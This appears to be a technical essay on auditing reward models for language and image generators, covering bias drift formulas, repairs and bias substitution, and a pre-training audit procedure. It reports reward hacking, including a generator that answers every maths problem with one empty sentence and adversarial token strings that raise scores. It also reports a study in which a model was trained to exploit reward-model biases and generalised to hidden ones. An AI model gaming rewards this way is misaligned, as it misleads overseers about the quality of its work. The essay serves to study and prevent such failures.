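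The opposite can also happen. A reward model might add half a point for bold text while the reference generator uses bold mainly in vague answers, which score badly. Optimisation would first make bold text rarer by removing the vague answers, then spread it among the precise answers that remained. The group comparison therefore predicts the early drift, while the attribute effect better predicts behaviour under heavy optimisation.

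If the score is a sum of attribute effects, an auditor can connect the two:

Cov(gⱼ, r) = Σₖ (effect of attribute k) × Cov(gⱼ, gₖ).

The auditor estimates the effects from edited pairs and the covariances between attributes from unedited responses by the reference generator. The same sum shows why removing the reward for one attribute can make another more common during optimisation. The auditor can also measure Cov(gⱼ, r) directly by drawing several responses to each prompt, labelling and scoring them, and calculating the covariance within each prompt. Pooling the prompts first would let the arbitrary constants C(x) affect the result.

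Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, apply this reasoning to agreement with a user's false belief. (They write β for the quantity written here as 1/β.) They prove a version that holds at any strength of optimisation:

drift = Cov₀(g, exp(r/β)) / Z(x),

where the covariance is taken under the reference generator. In principle, samples from the reference generator are therefore enough to predict the generator at any β. In practice, when β is small, the exponential gives nearly all the weight to a few very high-scoring responses, and a sample of ordinary size may contain none of them.

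Those rare responses can reverse the direction of the drift. Suppose half of the responses agree with the user. Of these, 99% score 0 and 1% score 10, while every response that corrects the user scores 1. Agreement has a lower mean score than correction (0.1 against 1), and at β = 10 its share falls slightly, to 48%. But its share rises to 60% at β = 2 and 99% at β = 1, because optimisation shifts probability towards the rare agreeing responses that score 10. An auditor who reports only an average effect would miss this, so it is worth examining the highest-scoring responses separately.

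For best-of-N, the drift has a similar formula:

drift = N · Cov₀(g, Uᴺ⁻¹),

where U is the share of the reference generator's responses that score no higher than the response in question. Only the ranking matters here. Doubling every score leaves best-of-N unchanged, but in reinforcement learning it has the same effect as halving β.

Shapira and colleagues also trace the difference in mean scores back to the annotators. If the Bradley-Terry formula fits the annotators' choices, a reward model trained on unlimited data scores agreement higher than correction on average exactly when the average log-odds of annotators choosing the agreeing response are positive. This average can be negative even if annotators usually choose agreement. For example, if they choose it 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, the average log-odds are about −0.09, and the reward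 model scores correction slightly higher on average.

### How common the attribute is to begin with

Suppose an attribute adds δ to the score of any response and is otherwise unrelated to the score. Optimisation then multiplies its odds by exp(δ/β):

p* / (1 − p*) = exp(δ/β) · p / (1 − p).

The table applies this to a fairly common attribute and a very rare one, and also gives the chance that best-of-64 samples at least one response with the attribute.

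| Prevalence before optimisation | After, δ/β = 2 | After, δ/β = 10 | Chance that any of 64 draws has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | Over 99.9% | 96% |
| One in a million | 0.0007% | 2% | 0.006% |

At β = 0.1, the two middle columns correspond to effects of only 0.2 points and 1 point. An auditor who considered only effect size would rank the two rows equally, although the first attribute could dominate the generator's writing and the second would barely appear.

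The last column is an upper limit on how often best-of-64 returns a response with the attribute, since that response must also outscore the other 63. Best-of-N can't multiply any attribute's prevalence by more than N. The formula for reinforcement learning has no such limit, but a real training run can reinforce only what the generator writes. In a run of 300,000 responses, an attribute with a prevalence of one in a million has about a 26% chance of appearing at least once.

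For example, triple spacing raised one reward model's score by about 1.2 points on questions about political opinions. At β = 0.1, an effect of that size would multiply the odds of triple spacing by roughly 160,000, enough to raise its frequency from one in a million responses to 14%. But a generator may never write triple spaces, and the automated search reached them through typing errors and doubled words, which training on the same scores would discourage.

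Rarity also protects against sycophancy in some cases. Shapira and colleagues point out that if the reference generator assigns high probability to the correct facts and almost never agrees with a false belief, p(1 − p) is close to zero and there is little agreement to amplify. The protection weakens as δ/β grows. An increase of only 2.3 in δ/β offsets each tenfold drop in prevalence, so the formula predicts that an effect of 1.4 points at β = 0.1 would bring a one-in-a-million attribute to about half of all responses.

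### When the earlier test predicted the drift

Shapira and colleagues tested the sign of the prediction on factual questions to which they added a user's mistaken belief, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each prompt, they instructed a language model to write 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. The responses that agreed had the higher mean score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts.

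They then split the prompts by the sign of that difference and ran best-of-N with a different generator. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. The test therefore predicted the direction of drift for a generator that had not written the test responses. This was a fairly easy prediction, though, because the same kind of score both defined the two groups and selected the responses.

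The evidence on reinforcement learning is weaker. A generator was more sycophantic across the whole set of prompts after training with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. This comparison doesn't separate the prompts where the reward models scored agreement higher from those where they scored correction higher, so it can't show that sycophancy increased where the scores predicted it would. Correction scored higher on most prompts, so the number of prompts alone doesn't explain the overall increase. The increase could still occur if the differences in score were larger on the prompts where agreement scored higher, or if the generator's probabilities of agreeing and correcting were closer to equal on those prompts.

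The formula also gives the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop the drift. For each prompt, the penalty is max(0, β log(A/C)), where A and C are the averages of exp(r/β) over agreeing and correcting responses, respectively. For an attribute that only adds δ to the score, the penalty equals δ. Shapira and colleagues prove that this correction changes the optimised generator as little as possible, but they did not train a generator with it.

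Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *From Lists to Emojis*, traced formatting biases from the training data to the trained generator. They built 200 pairs for each format by matching responses that contained it with copies that had it removed. They then trained a baseline reward model on comparisons that contained no bold text or lists. On the edited pairs, this model scored the bold version higher 57.5% of the time and the list version higher 51% of the time. Adding comparisons that favoured the formats, equal to 0.7% of the data for bold and 1.4% for lists, raised those figures to 83% and 80%.

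The researchers used the second reward model to train a generator that rarely wrote bold text. They tried DPO on a single batch of responses, DPO in three rounds with new responses each time, and PPO.

| Generator | Responses with bold text | Responses with lists |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.37% | 27.0% |
| DPO, single batch | 4.2% | 44.8% |
| DPO, three rounds | 26.9% | 55.6% |
| PPO | 22.7% | 46.9% |

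The edited pairs correctly predicted that bold text and lists would both become more common, but not the relative size of the increases. Three rounds of DPO multiplied the odds of bold text by about 99 and the odds of lists by only 3.4, although the reward model had favoured the two formats about equally often. Win rates don't measure how much extra reward the model gives a format, and it may have given much more for bold text than for lists. Many answers also have nothing to list, which would limit how common lists could become.

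A prevalence of 0.37% gives about 370 examples in 100,000 responses, which is plenty to train on. The three-round method also replaced the reference generator with the latest one after each round. In the ideal case, each replacement multiplies the probabilities by exp(r/β) again, so three rounds at one value of β have the same result as one round at a third of that value. With δ/β = 2, an attribute that starts at 5% would reach 28% after one round and 96% after three.

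The problem did not show up in the usual measures of progress. Over the three rounds, the generator's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, which adjusts for length and uses GPT-4 as its judge, rose from 10.2% to 33.1%. Part of that gain may have come from the formatting, because GPT-4 Turbo preferred the bold version in 80% of the edited pairs and the plain version in 1%, with the rest tied.

The drift was smaller with best-of-N. The researchers used a different generator, which already used bold text in 42.8% of its responses and lists in 57.1%. Choosing the best of up to 256 responses with the reward model that favoured both formats raised these to 51.9% and 64.4%. Other differences between the responses evidently mattered more to most of the choices, because with so many candidates, a bonus that outweighed everything else would have produced bold text on nearly every prompt where the generator ever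 used it.

The baseline reward model was almost neutral towards lists on the edited pairs, yet lists became more common under both best-of-N and DPO. With only 200 pairs, the 51% result has a margin of error of about seven points, so the test may have missed a modest bias. The covariance rule offers another explanation: if answers with lists also tend to be more thorough, and the model rewards thoroughness, lists will spread even when the list markers themselves don't affect the score. Zhang and colleagues did not check which explanation was right, but an auditor could do so by comparing scores among the generator's unedited responses. The distinction matters because an increase in lists may not be a fault if it comes with more thorough answers.

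### When the earlier test missed the failure

A process reward model scores each step of a solution instead of the whole response. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) applies three increasingly strong tests to such models: edited solutions, a search for harmful strings of tokens, and actual training.

In the first test, GPT-4o rephrased mathematical solutions, made them wordier or terser, or reordered the text within steps. On a scale from 0 to 1, these edits lowered scores by an average of only 0.01 to 0.04 for two 7-billion-parameter models, one Skywork and one Qwen. An auditor looking only at style would have passed both. Edits that broke the reasoning affected scores unevenly, and many corrupted solutions kept high scores. Even removing the question lowered the average score by only 0.07 for the Qwen model and 0.20 for the Skywork model.

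In the second test, the researchers used the reward models' gradients to find strings of up to 100 tokens that raised the scores of flawed solutions. On problems not used in the search, such a string raised the average score given by the 1.5-billion-parameter Skywork model from 0.305 to 0.924. It raised the average score given by the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model only slightly, and lowered the one given by the Qwen model.

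They then trained a small generator on problems from AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition, using the process reward models' scores as the only reward. Against the small Skywork model, the score climbed from about 0.1 to more than 0.8 while accuracy never rose above 3% to 4%. Against the Qwen model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The generator had learned to answer every problem with one sentence: "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The Qwen model scored each solution by its worst step, and this sentence makes no mathematical claim that could be marked wrong.

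The token search correctly indicated a problem with the small Skywork model but wrongly suggested that the Qwen model had none. The style edits could not have revealed the one-sentence answer because they all kept the solution in place. In hindsight, the small penalty for removing the question suggested that the Qwen model didn't require a response to engage with the problem. A direct test would have deleted all of the solution except its opening sentence.

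To find out how the generator had raised the Skywork score, the researchers rephrased its solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rephrasing reduced it to 0.472. They attribute the lost 0.169, or 43% of the gain, to style. In the first test, rephrasing had lowered Skywork scores by an average of only 0.02.

This could mean that training moved the generator towards solutions where style matters more. The covariance rule allows this because it depends on the current generator. But the first test used the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model and the training used the 1.5-billion-parameter one, so the smaller model may have been sensitive to style from the start. The problems also differed, and rephrasing may have damaged some of the solutions. The comparison can't separate these explanations, but it gives an auditor a reason to test the exact reward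 model that will be used in training, and to repeat the test on the generator's responses as training proceeds.

A reward model can also fail by ignoring an attribute that people dislike. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an image generator with several rewards, including a model of human preferences and an object detector that checks whether the requested items are present. Under every reward, they found images with distorted objects, duplicated limbs or merged bodies.

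They also collected 202 pairs of images, each pair for the same prompt, with one image containing such faults and the other free of them. The human-preference model scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the faulty one higher in 94, which is close to chance. The object detector, which can recognise a tennis racket even when it is too distorted to use, gave both images the same score in 143 pairs. Neither image in a pair is an edit of the other, so they may differ in other ways, but the results suggest that the rewards did little to discourage distorted objects.

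The paper reports this test after the training runs, so it explains the faults but did not predict them. Training may also have caused fewer of the faults than the printed examples suggest. On a benchmark where GPT-4o rates realism from 0 to 1, the smaller of two generators improved under every reward, for example from 0.355 to 0.452 with the human-preference model. The larger one fell from 0.547 to 0.475 with that reward but rose with some others. The distortions may often have existed before training and remained because no reward penalised them. Adding a reward for images without visible faults raised the smaller generator's score from 0.452 to 0.576, which suggests that the missing penalty was part of the problem.

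The training algorithm is another source of error in any forecast, because the formula gives the same best generator for a given reward and β whichever algorithm the developer uses. In practice, the same fault in a reward can have quite different consequences under different algorithms. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a deliberately extreme reward to train models that answer questions about images. The reward gave 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and −1 for anything else. For models with 8 billion parameters, a large language model judged 45.5% of the outputs to be reward hacking after training with one algorithm, and about two thirds after training with another. These rewards were fixed rules and no perturbation test came first, so the experiment does not test how well an audit predicts behaviour.

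### When rarity gives no protection

The argument from rarity assumes that a generator discovers an attribute by chance and then learns from the score. A language model could instead have read that reward models favour the attribute. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic created such a case in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They invented 52 biases and trained a version of Claude on synthetic documents that described them as real findings about reward models. One document claimed that reward models give higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate, even when chocolate doesn't belong in the dish.

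Reading the documents did not by itself make the model exploit the biases much more often. The researchers then trained it to exploit 47 of them, first with example responses and then with reinforcement learning on a simulated reward. They removed examples where any of the other five biases could have applied, and the simulated reward did not account for those five, but the model began to exploit them too.

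The model also responded to biases that it first encountered in a prompt. In one test, the prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favour answers with code blocks. When asked about a different article, on solar panels, the model put part of its answer in an unnecessary code block. To check that it was not just copying whatever the articles mentioned, the researchers compared its responses with those it gave when the articles attributed the preference to someone else. The difference grew over training.

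The exponential formula predicts no direct drift towards the five held-out biases, because the reward did not depend on them. The formula assumes that training can adjust the probabilities for each prompt separately. In a real language model, the same weights produce every response, so training on one set of habits can change others. Here the model seems to have learned a general tendency, roughly to do what reward models score highly, and to have taken the specific behaviours from text it had read. An attribute that was rare in the reference generator could become common in this way even if the reward never reinforced it.

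The experiment was designed to produce this result. The documents stated the biases explicitly, and the training rewarded dozens of them at once, which is very unlike ordinary training. The effect also depends on the training method, as Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) found in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* when they gave Llama 3.3 70B the same documents. The model exploited the held-out biases more often after DPO, whereas training it only to imitate high-scoring responses made it exploit them less often than before, perhaps because a held-out bias could have applied in some of the imitated examples but didn't. Biases introduced in the prompt had only a small effect, with largely overlapping confidence intervals.

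Sheshadri and colleagues produced their training examples by telling the model that its goal was to maximise a reward model's score and having it plan how to do so before answering. An auditor could give the reference generator a similar instruction and see which attributes appear. If an attribute is almost absent from ordinary samples but common under this instruction, the generator already associates it with high scores, so its rarity in ordinary samples is weak evidence that training will not make it more common.

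## Repairing a reward model and why passing the audit again is not proof

When an audit finds that a reward model scores responses higher for an attribute that people don't value, the developer can correct the scores or retrain the model. Either repair will usually let the model pass the test it failed. Passing is weaker evidence than it seems, because the test doesn't measure which attributes occur together in the generator's own responses, and this also affects what the generator learns from the repaired scores.

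### Subtracting a penalty

The quickest repair leaves the reward model as it is and subtracts a penalty from each score:

new score = r(x, y) − λ · g(x, y),

where g measures the attribute and λ sets its price. If the audit found that every 100 words of padding add 0.5 points, the developer would charge 0.5 points per 100 words. Gaebler and colleagues' penalty on sycophancy worked this way. The developer needs no new training data and can change the price at any time, but has to measure the attribute in every response that the generator writes. Counting words is cheap, while grading sycophancy takes another language model.

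A single penalty is crude when the effect varies between prompts. Suppose padding adds 1 point to answers to casual questions and nothing to mathematical solutions, and the audit set contains equal numbers of each. A penalty of 0.5, the average, removes only half of the reward for padding casual answers. It also lowers the scores of long mathematical solutions, which the original reward model did not over-reward. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites an experiment by Bu and colleagues in which two ways of removing the effect of length from a reward model more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators preferred the longer response.

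Developers can also set λ, the penalty per unit of the attribute, to the attribute's coefficient (its linear reliance) in a regression of scores on attributes. On the audit set, this makes that coefficient exactly zero and leaves the other attributes' coefficients unchanged. The repaired scores are therefore certain to pass the same regression test, regardless of how optimising against them affects a generator.

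### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Retraining changes the reward model itself. The developer adds counterfactual pairs to the training comparisons and marks the better response in each pair, or a tie if the attribute should make no difference. Bharadwaj et al. and He et al. both used this kind of repair, and both targeted attributes that had already been identified.

Crome, the method in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, tries to stop a reward model from relying on spurious attributes without naming them. A language model lists the attributes that make an answer to a given question good, such as accuracy and relevance. It then rewrites answers to change one of these attributes at a time, improving weaker answers and worsening stronger ones. The better version in each pair is labelled "preferred", which teaches the reward model to respond to these attributes.

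Crome teaches the reward model what to ignore by pairing two answers with an unrelated question. For example, an accurate answer about blood pressure and an inaccurate one are equally useless as replies to "How do I poach an egg?" Crome labels them a tie, and training pushes their scores together, so the model should learn not to reward differences in length, tone or formatting between them. Crome does this with its own rewritten pairs as well as the original human comparisons, because a rewrite that makes an answer clearer may also make it longer. It keeps only the new pairs on which an ordinary reward model is wrong or unsure.

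On the RewardBench test set, Crome raised average accuracy by up to 5.4% over the baselines, with gains of up to 13.2% on safety and 7.2% on reasoning. (The paper's introduction gives the average gain as 4.5% in one passage.) Crome was also more robust to the edits in reWordBench, and it improved best-of-N selection across a range of N, including on safety prompts and school mathematics. The best-of-N results are more relevant here because a larger N gives the reward model more chances to pick a response with some rare flaw.

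One possible weakness is that a reward model may learn to ignore style when neither answer addresses the question but still reward it when both do. The gains on reWordBench, where the answers do address the question, suggest that at least some of what the model learns also applies in that case.

*DynaCF* uses counterfactual edits to reweight existing training comparisons rather than adding new pairs. For each comparison, it averages the score changes Δ caused by surface edits to the preferred response and adds a penalty for edits that reverse the preference. The comparison's weight is max(0.1, 1 − s), where s is that total. An average change of 0.3 with no reversals gives a weight of 0.7.

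This weighting raised accuracy on the hard comparisons in RM-Bench, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, from 41.3% to 50.0% for a 4-billion-parameter reward model and from 49.8% to 54.4% for an 8-billion-parameter one. The weights had to be updated during training. When the researchers computed them only once, before training, accuracy on the hard comparisons fell to 38.5%, below that of ordinary training, because the untrained model had not yet developed the biases the weights were meant to correct. The reported tests all use fixed benchmarks, so they don't show what a generator would learn from the repaired scores.

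### What a repair can do to the generator

*Reward Bias Substitution* classifies the result of a repair by comparing two generators. Both start from the same reference generator and use the same β, but one is optimised against the original scores and the other against the repaired scores. The classification depends on how their true quality differs and on whether they differ in the average level of any spurious attribute other than the repaired one.

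| True quality after the repair | Other spurious attributes unchanged | Another spurious attribute changes |
|---|---|---|
| Higher | Success | Contaminated success |
| The same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Lower | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

Contaminated success is the easiest failure to overlook. Because the responses are better, the developer has little reason to check whether the generator has also picked up a new habit. If it has, the next round of training starts with that habit already in place.

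Overcorrection can mean that the penalty was too large, or that the attribute carried useful information and the developer should not have removed it. To find out which, the developer can repeat the optimisation with a quarter, half and three quarters of the penalty. If one of these gives better responses than no penalty, the full penalty was too large. If none does, a smaller penalty won't fix the repair.

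The outcome can also depend on which audit set the developer used to calculate the penalty. In a simulation, the researchers used a reward that contained length and length squared, so it rose with length for most answers but fell for very short ones. When the audit set had answers of typical length, the regression gave length a coefficient of 1.0. When the answers averaged 1.5 standard deviations shorter, the coefficient was −1.4, so subtracting the length term rewarded the generator for length. The repair based on typical answers lowered true quality by 0.10, while the one based on short answers happened to raise it by 0.14, although another spurious attribute also changed in both cases.

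### One audit result and two different generators

An invented case shows how a correct repair can create a new problem. Suppose that length and confidence each have a variance of one in the reference generator's responses and follow a bell curve. The reward model pays 1 point per unit of length and 0.5 per unit of confidence, and β = 1. The covariance rule for early drift then holds at any strength of optimisation, because optimisation moves the averages of the two attributes without changing their covariance:

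drift in confidence = [1 × Cov(length, confidence) + 0.5 × 1] / β.

The developer removes the reward for length, which replaces the first 1 in the formula with 0. If length and confidence are uncorrelated in the reference generator, confidence drifts by 0.5 both before and after the repair, so the repair has done exactly what the developer wanted.

Now suppose that the correlation between length and confidence is −0.5, because this generator's longer answers tend to hedge more. Before the repair, the drift in confidence is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0, because the reward for length favours long, hedged answers and cancels out the reward for confidence. After the repair, only the reward for confidence remains, so the drift is 0.5 and the generator becomes more confident.

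The audit gives the same results in both cases because the reward model's score for a response doesn't depend on which generator the developer later trains. The effect of length falls from 1 to 0, and the effect of confidence stays at 0.5.

A negative correlation of this kind is plausible. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites research in which language models hedged and elaborated more when they were unsure. It also examines sycophancy in 14,375 responses from eight language models to people who had described a conflict on Reddit and whom other users had judged to be at fault. Responses that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for differences between models and prompts. If a generator's responses follow this pattern, a reward for length holds sycophancy down, and removing that reward would let sycophancy rise.

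The direction of the correlation isn't dependable, though. When the same models gave a separate one-word verdict on who was at fault, siding with the user was not reliably associated with the length of the full response. In an experiment by Beigi and colleagues, which the paper also cites, a generator trained to exploit either wordiness or sycophancy also increased the other. An auditor therefore has to measure the correlation in the reference generator they are using.

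### Why no score on the audit set can separate the outcomes

Adding accuracy to the invented case produces all four main outcomes. Suppose that accuracy is the only attribute that makes a response better, that the reward model gives 1 point per unit of accuracy, and that accuracy is uncorrelated with confidence. Removing the reward for length then changes each of the other two attributes by the negative of that attribute's correlation with length.

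| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with accuracy | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The four rows have the same reward model, repair and audit set, and differ only in the reference generator. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves its first theorem with an almost identical construction. For any β, there are four reference generators that lead to the four outcomes while every score computed on the audit set stays the same. These scores include ranking accuracy, win rates, accuracy adjusted for style, regression coefficients and any combination of them. The theorem holds even if the auditor knows the true quality of every response in the audit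 set, so better labels or a larger set of the same kind would not help.

The theorem shows that repairs with different outcomes can get the same audit result, but not how often repairs go wrong. It also assumes that the audit set differs from the reference generator's own output. An auditor who samples from that generator and knows β can estimate both optimised generators without training either. They weight each response by exp(r/β), where r is the original score for one estimate and the repaired score for the other. Like Shapira and colleagues' drift formula, this method can miss rare high-scoring responses, but the auditor is still much better off than with a public benchmark.

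Tests based on rankings also miss any change in the scale of the scores, which affects reinforcement learning in the same way as a change in β. Repairs usually change the spread of the scores. In the two-attribute case with no correlation, removing the reward for length cuts the scores' standard deviation from 1.12 to 0.5. Many developers divide scores by their standard deviation to stabilise training. Here, that division would raise the effective reward for confidence from 0.45 to 1, so the repair would more than double the drift in confidence even though the two attributes are unrelated. Reporting the standard deviation before and after a repair takes almost no effort and would reveal this.

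### What extra evidence is enough

By the second theorem, an auditor can identify the outcome by measuring true quality and the average of every spurious attribute in the two optimised generators. This follows almost directly from the definitions, since those measurements define the outcomes. In practice, the auditor has to optimise the generators and measure the results, though best-of-N or a short reinforcement learning run will do as an approximation. The auditor also needs a measure of quality that doesn't share the reward model's faults, and has to treat changes within the margin of error as zero.

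The researchers recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the comparison with at least two reference generators from different model families. The same measurements work for methods such as DPO that have no separate reward model, because they need only the generators from before and after the repair.

The guarantee covers only the attributes that the auditor tracks. A repair could leave length, confidence and sycophancy unchanged but push the generator towards unnecessary refusals, and it would still pass the comparison if average quality rose. The comparison also uses only averages. If half of a generator's responses became much more confident and the other half much more hedged, its average confidence could stay the same while nearly every response got worse in tone.

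### A length penalty in a real training run

To look for bias substitution, the researchers trained a Llama model with 3 billion parameters against Skywork-V2-8B, the reward model in which Wang and colleagues had searched for unlisted biases. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several responses to a prompt and reinforces those that score above their average. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward per 100 tokens and trained four models at each setting.

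Afterwards, they asked the generators open-ended questions from TriviaQA and had them state how likely each answer was to be right. They also tested the generators on multiple-choice questions from MMLU.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
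| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |

The penalty shortened the responses as intended. At 8 points, it also raised stated confidence, sharply lowered accuracy on the trivia questions, and made confidence a poorer guide to which answers were right. Training without a penalty caused none of these side effects, so the penalty was responsible. A developer who had checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have called the repair a success. There was no clear trend in how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected.

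This meets the paper's definition of harmful bias substitution, with trivia accuracy as the proxy for true quality. It is less clear that optimisation pressure moved from length to confidence, as the name implies. Stated confidence exceeded accuracy by 24 percentage points without a length penalty and by 43 with the largest one. Falling accuracy accounts for 15 points of that 19-point increase, so the generators became more overconfident mainly because they got more answers wrong. The researchers did not test whether the reward model's preference for confident answers caused the change, but they think it likely because a length penalty discourages hedging and reward models tend to score hedged answers lower.

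There was also very little length inflation to repair, since training without a penalty added only 12 tokens. The largest penalty cut responses well below their original length. The 4-point penalty roughly restored that length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to be certain of with four runs. The clear damage therefore came from a penalty much larger than needed. The accuracy of 0.41 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.52.

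This result comes from one small generator, trained with one reward model on one set of prompts, and larger generators may respond differently. Miao and colleagues, whose work the paper reviews, provide some support for it. They applied the same kind of length penalty to three other generators with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using a different reward model. Quality still declined late in training, this time through over-cautious refusals. But they showed the refusals only through examples and did not compare how often penalised and unpenalised generators refused.

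### Two published corrections under best-of-64

The researchers also retested two published corrections for length bias on the five reward models from *One Bias After Another*. One was that paper's own method, which removes a length direction from the reward model's internal representation. The other, by Huang and colleagues, fits a smooth curve of score against length across many responses and subtracts it. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters generated 64 responses to each prompt, and the researchers selected the one each reward model scored highest before and after the correction.

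On general requests from AlpacaEval, the fitted curve worked very well by its own standard, cutting the average size of the correlation between score and length from 0.316 to 0.037 across pooled responses to all prompts. But best-of-N compares only responses to the same prompt. Within prompts, the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, and for three of the five reward models it changed from positive to negative.

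For example, suppose one prompt has answers of 100 and 120 words that both score 1, and a harder prompt has answers of 300 and 320 words that both score 3. Length makes no difference within either prompt, but across all four answers the score rises by about 0.01 per word. Subtracting that trend lowers the longer answer's score in each pair by about 0.2 relative to the shorter one's, which introduces a length penalty that the reward model didn't have.

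The table shows the correlation between score and length within AlpacaEval prompts. It also shows how often a judge preferred the responses chosen after each correction to those chosen before it, with an adjustment for length.

| Reward model | Correlation: original | After fitted curve | After removing direction | Win rate: fitted curve | Win rate: removing direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 | 0.048 | 0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
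| Ai2 Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.134 | −0.065 | 0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.065 | −0.138 | 0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
| Skywork Qwen 0.6B | 0.088 | −0.228 | 0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Correcting with the fitted curve made the chosen responses significantly worse for two reward models and better for two. On school mathematics problems, the Ai2 model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9%. Removing the direction did better overall, improving the AlpacaEval choices for four of the five models. But the Ai2 model then had the lowest win rate in the table, even though its within-prompt correlation with length had dropped almost to zero. Successfully correcting for length therefore did not guarantee better responses.

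Most of these differences are small. The researchers used one setting of the fitted curve for every reward model, while Huang and colleagues had allowed for tuning. Some of the researchers also worked on the competing method. The researchers did not measure other attributes in the chosen responses, so the failures could be either overcorrection or bias substitution.

### What published repairs and benchmarks leave out

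Among 30 published works on reducing bias in preference learning, the researchers found none that reported enough to establish a clean success. Five showed true quality falling in at least one setting, counting the two corrections the researchers had retested. Another 12 showed improved quality in an optimised generator but did not report the effect on a stated list of other spurious attributes. The remaining 13 did not measure the effect on an optimised generator's quality. None of the 30 measured confidence after optimisation. Some of these repairs may well have worked despite the missing measurements, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

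Many of these works rely on benchmark accuracy, which Shang and colleagues found to be a weak guide to training. *Reward Bias Substitution* reviews further evidence. Wen and colleagues trained ten reward models on data with increasing label noise, optimised a generator against each, and used the other reward models as stand-ins for the ground truth. The rank correlation between RewardBench accuracy and the results of optimisation was 0.75 for best-of-N and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy is useful for ruling out bad reward models, but models with similar accuracy still led to substantially different results. Testing more responses per prompt raised the correlation by only about 0.05.

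Ivison and colleagues compared four reward models. The one with the highest RewardBench score (79.8) produced the weakest generator, and one that scored 73.6 produced the strongest. But the generators' average scores differed by only 1.2 points, and each came from a single run.

A repair can also work while barely changing benchmark accuracy. Shen and colleagues retrained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on contrasting instructions, which changed its accuracy by at most one point. Human raters still found the generator trained against it significantly more useful, by 57.8% to 50.9%.

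## Using the audit to decide whether to optimise

A developer can combine the measurements above into a single check before training. The check takes the reward model, an audit set, at least two reference generators and the penalty weight β planned for training. It produces a table of attributes and one of four decisions: proceed, repair the reward model, limit the optimisation, or reject the reward model.

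### The procedure

1. List the attributes to test. For each one, write down whether people want more of it, want less of it or don't mind, and whether the answer depends on the prompt.
2. Estimate each attribute effect from counterfactual pairs, with a confidence interval.
3. Score the three or four strongest attributes in every combination, which takes 8 or 16 versions of each response, to find interactions.
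4. Search for unlisted attributes and add any that survive validation to the list.
5. Measure how common each attribute is in the ordinary responses of each reference generator.
6. Run best-of-N with each generator at rising values of N, such as 4, 16 and 64.
7. At each N, record the drift in every attribute. Have people, or a judge that doesn't share the reward model's faults, compare the selected responses with ordinary ones.
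8. Compare the results with limits fixed in advance, and decide.

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that an auditor can't distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one using scores on a fixed audit set, so the best-of-N trial is necessary. The auditor needs to draw only 64 responses to each prompt, since random subsets of them give the results for smaller N.

The developer proceeds if people prefer the selected responses at every N and no unwanted attribute exceeds its limit. If the audit finds a specific fault, such as rewarding padding, the developer should repair it. If quality holds at N = 16 but falls at N = 64, the developer can raise β or stop training early. If quality falls even at N = 4, or several repairs have failed, it's better to reject the reward model and collect new preference data.

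### A worked example

Suppose a developer has a reward model for a general assistant and plans to train at β = 0.2. Scores for responses to the same prompt have a standard deviation of about 1 point. The audit gives these results for the first reference generator:

| Attribute | People want | Effect (points) | Prevalence | Drift at N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
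| Padding | Less | +0.5 | 30% | +9 | +16 | +22 | Repair |
| Confident phrasing | No more | +0.2 | 40% | 0 | −1 | −2 | Retest after repair |
| Lists | Don't mind | 0.0 | 25% | +6 | +11 | +15 | Accept |
| Agreement with a user's mistake | Less | −0.4 | 10% | −3 | −5 | −6 | Accept |
| Invented quotations | None | +1.2 | 0.2% | +0.3 | +0.8 | +1.7 | Repair |

Drift is in percentage points. The invented figures assume that the rest of each score follows a bell curve. People prefer the selected response to an ordinary one in 57% of comparisons at N = 4, 60% at N = 16 and 55% at N = 64, so quality has begun to fall by N = 64.

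Padding is the obvious fault. Lists become more common under optimisation even though they don't themselves raise the score, because this generator's answers with lists are more thorough and score 0.3 points higher on average. The developer accepts the increase in lists because people want thorough answers and don't mind lists.

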